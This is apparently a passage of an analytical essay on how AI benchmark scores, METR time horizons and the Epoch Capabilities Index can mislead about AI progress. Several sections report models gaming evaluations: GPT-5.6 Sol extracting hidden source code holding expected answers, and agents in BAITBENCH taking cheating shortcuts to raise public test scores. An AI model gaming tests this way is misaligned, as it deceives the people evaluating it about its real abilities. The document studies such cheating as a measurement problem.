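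The smaller gain is still a large jump, and the squared scoring rule may not be its main cause. ARC Prize says frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game. A model that either fails a level or completes it efficiently would show much the same rise under a milder rule. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called it a "meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page.

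A harness can also help far more on some items than on others. Researchers built one around three of ARC-AGI-3's public games, then tried it on others. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, while a customer using OpenAI's own features learns more from the adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both.

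### Baselines that are too low

Poor test conditions can also lower only the "before" score in a comparison. Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that several reinforcement learning papers had understated their models' scores before training, which inflated the reported gains.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of mathematics problems, but a badly chosen prompt or answer format reduces its recorded score to 40%. After training, it uses the expected format and scores 62%. The recorded gain is 22 points, but a better prompt could have produced 20 of them without training. Testing the original model with several prompts and a more forgiving answer checker would reveal this. The problem resembles training on the test task, where a model also appears to gain an ability when it has mostly learned how to answer.

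### When correct answers count as wrong

The River Crossing puzzles without a solution are an extreme case of a common fault in benchmarks. If a share d of the items rejects correct answers, then

highest honest score = 1 − d

If a share d of a benchmark's items are faulty, a model that solves a share s of the sound items and fails all the faulty ones scores s × (1 − d). For the impossible puzzles, d is 1, so the highest possible score is 0. With d at 0.3, a model that solves every sound item scores 70%. A series of improving models would seem to stall there, then jump towards 100% when testers switched to a corrected benchmark.

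In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Automatic tests decide whether a model's change to the code is correct. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. This limits the highest achievable score to roughly 84%.

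OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and a faulty problem is more likely than a sound one to be in that group. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 problems would therefore put the ceiling too low, at about 41%. But the remaining 362 problems may include some faulty ones, so the true ceiling could be below 84%.

A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. To reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model would have to pass at least 32 of the 82 faulty problems. It might do so because it saw the original solutions in training and remembers the details that the tests require, or because it found a way to read or manipulate the tests.

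SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, seems to fit this description. In July 2026, an OpenAI audit judged about 30% of its tasks broken, which would limit scores to 70%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

That doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers, because the formula assumes that a broken task rejects every honest solution. For example, a test may require a function name that the instructions never mention. It would reject many correct solutions, but a solution that follows the project's usual naming style might pass. Other broken tasks may have tests that are too lenient, which raises scores. If a third of the broken tasks were of these kinds, the ceiling would be 80%, and a score of 80.3% would be unremarkable. An audit's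 estimate is also uncertain, and a score may come from a different selection of tasks than the auditors checked.

The formula works better for mathematics problems with a single answer. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong, and a model that gives the key's answer has either made the same mistake as the key's author or seen the key. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest section, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43.

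The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on the corrected version. The repairs could explain only a small part of that rise. If 42% of the original problems had rejected correct answers, a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the sound problems, so the repairs would account for about 4 points of the 93-point rise. They would matter more for high scores, because with that many faulty problems, a model that answered everything correctly would have scored only 58%.

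### Answers in the training data

A leak raises scores instead of limiting them. If a model has memorised a share m of a benchmark's answers and can solve a share h of the rest by itself, then

score = m + (1 − m) × h

Leaked answers can affect one model's score and not the next's, because developers collect their training data at different times and filter it differently. The example below uses three invented models, and only the second had half of the answers in its training data.

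| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems the model can solve by itself | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Answers it has memorised | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Score on the published benchmark | 40% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Score on fresh problems | 40% | 45% | 50% |

Scores on the published benchmark jump by 32.5 points and then fall sharply, while the models' ability rises by 5 points from each model to the next. If the leak also reached the third model, its score would stay high and readers could not detect the leak from the curve.

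The obvious way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data for them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this can miss paraphrased questions and datasets built from the benchmark. Outsiders usually can't search the data, so they have to look for signs of leakage in a model's answers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

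The ARC Prize Foundation noticed such a sign when it tested Gemini 3 on earlier ARC puzzles. These puzzles represent coloured grids as numbers, and the prompt included neither the benchmark's name nor the colour each number stood for. Yet the model's reasoning correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is strong evidence that ARC material was in its training data, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private test questions. The foundation suspects that developers instead generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions.

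Fresh questions offer a more general check. If an old and a new test are equally hard, the share of memorised answers is

m = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score)

For the second model in the table, this gives (0.725 − 0.45) / 0.55, or 50%. The calculation works only if the tests are equally hard. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on problems from the 2025 AIME competition than on those from 2024, although people did better on the 2025 problems. They suggest that the 2024 problems may have leaked. The human scores make it less likely that the 2025 test was harder, but problems that are easy for people can be hard for models. Each year also has only 30 problems, so chance could explain a sizeable gap.

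Prasad and colleagues compared performance on public and hidden data under controlled conditions. They gave seven AI agents artificial datasets and asked them to build statistical models that scored well on a public test set. On two of the three tasks, the agents could raise that score by looking up related training examples instead of learning the general pattern. The third dataset was pure noise, so no legitimate method could do better than guessing. The shortcuts that raised public scores did not work on a hidden test set.

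AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating. On the task scored by accuracy, scores in these runs typically fell by 25 points from the public to the hidden set, compared with half a point in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so their verdicts don't independently confirm that a large drop is a sign of cheating. Of the runs they considered honest on this task, 69% also did slightly worse on the hidden set, so a small drop is weak evidence of a leak.

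ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55, and the foundation uses only private games for official scores. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. But the private games are deliberately harder and use different mechanics, so a model's lower score on them could reflect their difficulty as well as a leak of the public games.

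Private questions can also become a less fair test without anyone reading them. If a developer makes 100 versions of a model that only guesses on a 100-item true-or-false test and keeps the best-scoring one, that version will typically score about 62% on the test but about 50% on new questions. Each score a developer receives reveals a little about the answers, so a private set stays fair for longer if developers can query it only rarely.

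## Time horizons and capability indexes

Most benchmarks can track progress for only a year or two before the best models come close to full marks, as they have on the hardest section of FrontierMath. To follow progress for longer, researchers combine easy and hard tests into one scale. Two prominent scales in debates about frontier models are METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured in points. On both, progress can look steady or sudden depending on the researchers' choices.

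### From human hours to a curve

Kwa and colleagues introduced the first of these scales in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

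METR starts by paying professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no usable human times, a researcher or other expert usually estimates the length instead. Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

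chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. This is the logistic formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the item's difficulty. The horizon at any other success rate p follows by rearranging it:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

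On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/4, so β = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The curve with that slope gives the horizon for every other success rate.

| Success rate | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5's horizon | 52 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 seconds |

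One model can therefore have a horizon of a working week or a few seconds. The figures at the two ends are extrapolations, and it would be a mistake to take the 7 seconds literally. In January, one of the method's main developers wrote for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. If 2% of those tasks were broken, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

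Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% shortens time horizons but doesn't necessarily change how fast they grow. If all models had Opus 4.5's slope β, every horizon would shrink by a factor of nearly 11 and the doubling time would stay the same. With a doubling time of seven months, models would reach any given task length at 80% about two years after reaching it at 50%. If the slope differs between models, the 50% and 80% horizons grow by different factors. Suppose the 50% horizon rises from 60 to 240 minutes. If β is 0.6 for both models, the 80% horizon also rises fourfold, but if β is 0.8 for the second, it rises sevenfold.

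The slope is also the least reliable part of the fit. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons after changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's record was now strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve was steeper because it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The formula has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the easy and hard ends separately, so an 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% one.

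### One table, several speeds

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and recalculated the trend. The table shows the doubling times for three starting dates. The last two columns are calculated from the new suite's figures, and the final one shows what a 320-minute horizon, Opus 4.5's value on the new suite, would grow to in a year.

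| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both suites, as one would expect if progress had sped up. But a later start also leaves fewer models, so the newest ones, whose horizons are the least certain, have more influence on the fitted line. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one.

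The measured growth rate depends on the choice of tasks as well as the dates. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on METR's old task suite and 3.6 minutes on the new one, while GPT-5's horizon went from 138 minutes to 214. Between these two models, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one, or a doubling every 159 days versus every 109 days, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite an improvement, but it had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, so neither growth rate is uniquely correct.

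Time horizons differ even more between fields. According to METR's January caveats, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR has found exponential growth in several fields, so the general pattern is more reliable than any specific horizon in hours. According to the same caveats, the long-run slope was the important result, and it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

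### At the edge of the suite

Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that this result did much to make progress seem to be accelerating. He adds that its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

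Much of this jump depends on a few tasks. In METR's March analysis, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10% but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. If GPT-5.2's estimate stayed the same, the gap between the two models would shrink from a factor of 2 to about 1.2. Opus 4.6's drop comes almost entirely from four public machine learning research tasks, on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorised answers, so the gain on those tasks may well be real.

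The same analysis came after METR found a mistake in its own fitting program. The program penalised steep curves, which made all the slopes too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, exaggerating the growth between them. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. On a trend that doubles every 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of growth, which matters little over several years but a good deal when comparing two models released two months apart.

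Errors in the human times are harder to fix. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It believes 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because upward errors help put tasks at the top of the list. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, though this range is very uncertain.

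Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. Suppose all five take exactly 16 hours, a model's curve has a slope of 0.6, and its horizon depends on these tasks alone. Passing three would then imply a horizon of 31 hours, and passing four would imply 161 hours. The other tasks constrain the real fit, but they provide little information about lengths they don't include. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

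### When the model cheats

A scoring decision can outweigh all of these errors. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its usual harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
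|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the horizon interpreted that way can't serve as evidence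 for or against the trend.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

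In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI for research. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that the models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. This is a useful warning against assuming that time horizons measured on clean tests apply to messy work. It is weaker evidence about how fast the models improved, because employees choose what to delegate. If they delegate harder work as models improve, the success rate at a given task length will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

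### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR needs human times for every task. The research group Epoch AI avoids this by working from scores that already exist. Its index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The fitting program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values if other models link their tests, much as two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings. When models reach the ceiling of one benchmark, harder ones can still measure the differences between them. Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

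Averaging across benchmarks can almost hide a large gain on one of them. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, but the two are only 4 points apart on the index, at 166 and 162. Both results would be accurate if Astra made a large gain on games without instructions and modest gains elsewhere, which may be the case, so the small gap on the index doesn't show that the ARC-AGI-3 gain is an illusion.

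Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and sets a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A single number can't show that reversal. A developer who cares only about software would conclude that Astra did not advance the frontier.

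### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra's 166 in September 2026 fits the faster rate. On this evidence, the rate of progress increased once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

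Epoch AI also looked for a break in other measures of capability and found one in several, at about the time developers released the first reasoning models. This agreement makes it less likely that the break is an accident of one measure. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where easily checked answers suit reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

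### Mythos Preview, leap or trend

The two scales seemed to give different results for Mythos Preview. After METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph, because METR could no longer measure the limit of what models can do. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus cited a chart by Naam and replied that the model was close to trend on Epoch's index. He also objected that METR's graph covers only software tasks, that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that much of the recent progress probably came from tools around the models.

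The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Wildeford worried about the test's range, and a horizon of at least 16 hours could reflect either a leap or another step along a fast trend. Marcus is right that the index covers more subjects, but that breadth would dilute a leap confined to software and cybersecurity. Mythos Preview did stand out there, as the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack.

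Marcus adds that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for anyone who demands 80% success. This is true, and 80% horizons fall among shorter tasks, of which METR has many, rather than at the edge of the suite. But they are still imprecise, because METR derives them from the same two-parameter curve, and reasonable alternatives to that curve raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that, judging by public models alone, there could be a case for a single step up at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line.

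One new model above the trend isn't enough to tell a one-time step in an index from a steeper trend. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year, and six months after the latest model on that trend, a new one scores 4 points above the trend. The cause could be a one-off gain of 4 points or a doubling of the rate. After another six months, models would still be 4 points above the old trend if the gain was a one-off, but 8 points above it if the rate had doubled.

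The data on the unreleased models come from METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its main estimate, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier figure of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the claim rests partly on a plotted line that gets about twice as steep.

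METR named several weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the speed-up. The years from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most useful, which Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed these points.

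### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI calculates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at 80% success. Late in 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling about every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. By May, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above even the faster trend. For comparison, AISI put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

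In a short series, a single new model can change the slope of the whole trend line, so a revision of this size does not mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between the two announcements. For example, if three models released eight months apart have horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes, the horizon doubles every eight months. If a fourth model arrives four months later with a horizon of 160 minutes, the series contains four doublings in 20 months, or one every five months. That average falls between the old pace and the pace of the latest step, which was one doubling every two months. Results from later models are needed to tell whether that step began a faster trend.

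METR's software tasks and AISI's cyber tasks give similar recent doubling times, which is some evidence that neither figure is peculiar to one suite. But both suites reward programming skill, and both groups tested many of the same models.

### Whether the steps are equal

In this debate, every claim that progress has sped up compares gains at different levels of the scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, records only order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences have equal meaning, so one may only stretch or shift the numbers. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one may only stretch them.

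If a capability score is only ordinal, rescaling it can make steady growth look like acceleration, or the reverse. The table shows this by scaling the scores of five imaginary models, released a year apart, in two ways.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Steady |
| Square of the score, divided by 10 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 160 | 250 | Grows from 30 to 90 |
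| Square root of the score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | Shrinks from 1.3 to 0.8 |

All three rows put the models in the same order. Nothing in the numbers shows which row has the right spacing.

Epoch's index looks better than ordinal, because its formula uses differences between capability and difficulty. If the formula is right, only stretching and shifting are allowed, and neither affects a claim that one slope is 90% steeper than another. The choice of 130 and 150 as anchors is then harmless. But the data can't establish that the formula has the right unit. Suppose one replaces every capability and difficulty with its exponential, so that C′ = e^C and D′ = e^D. The formula becomes

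expected score = 1 / (1 + (D′/C′)^a)

The rewritten formula predicts the same scores as the original, so it fits equally well. A steady yearly rise in C becomes exponential growth in C′. METR's formula has the same form, with task length in place of D′ and the horizon in place of C′. METR's charts usually show the logarithm of the horizon, which turns exponential growth back into a straight line.

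The index's acceleration from about 8 to about 15 points a year would disappear if a point at the top of the scale represented roughly half as much ability as one at the bottom. Benchmark scores cannot rule this out. The timing is some evidence against it, because a smooth change in the value of a point would bend the trend gradually, and Epoch finds a break near the arrival of reasoning models. However, there are so few frontier models and the data are so noisy that a break is hard to distinguish from a gradual bend.

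Time horizons can accelerate even when ability rises steadily. METR's January caveats mention the argument that a system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. Suppose the horizon is proportional to 1/(10 − ability), and ability rises by 1 each year. From ability 5 to 9, the horizon grows by 25%, then 33%, then 50%, then 100%, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, and a year later it is infinite. In the AI Futures timelines model, the setting for how strongly horizons accelerate in this way can move the predicted date for AI automating programming from 2028 to 2050.

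In *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978), the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus explained the consequences for experiments. Suppose one group's recall of a word list falls from 90% to 80% after a delay, and another group's falls from 60% to 40%. The second group seems to forget twice as much. But the odds of recall fall from 9 to 4 in the first group and from 1.5 to 0.67 in the second, a factor of 2.25 in both cases. To say that one group forgets faster, a researcher needs to know how recall relates to memory strength. The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark whose best score rises from 40% to 60% one year and from 80% to 90% two years later. The second gain is half as large as the first in percentage points but the same size in log-odds.

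A unit is easier to defend if it comes from outside the test. Wei made this kind of argument about the horizontal axis of scaling curves, in reply to the charge that the jumps were artefacts of a logarithmic scale. He considered that scale the natural one because developers enlarge models by multiples. If a score is 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% at 10, 20, 40 and 80 billion parameters, it rises in a straight line on a linear axis and ever more steeply on a logarithmic one. A developer who pays for each doubling gets the largest gain from the last one, but someone who wants to know what each extra billion parameters adds would find the same gain of one percentage point throughout.

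Human hours are an external unit for the vertical axis, useful to a firm that wants to know how long a task it can delegate, but they measure the benefit poorly. METR's author points out that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because failures on longer tasks may be more complex and take more human work to fix. Training compute is another possible unit. For example, a new method could be described as equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, regardless of how the ability scale is numbered.

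Some comparisons hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. Loftus showed that no such rescaling can undo a reversal in which two groups change places. Astra and Fable 5.1 show this kind of reversal, since Astra leads in mathematics but trails in software. Speeds can also be compared if they cover the same range of capability. If one developer takes 20 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another takes ten, the second was faster on any such scale. This method can't show that the frontier itself has accelerated, because the frontier passes each level only once.
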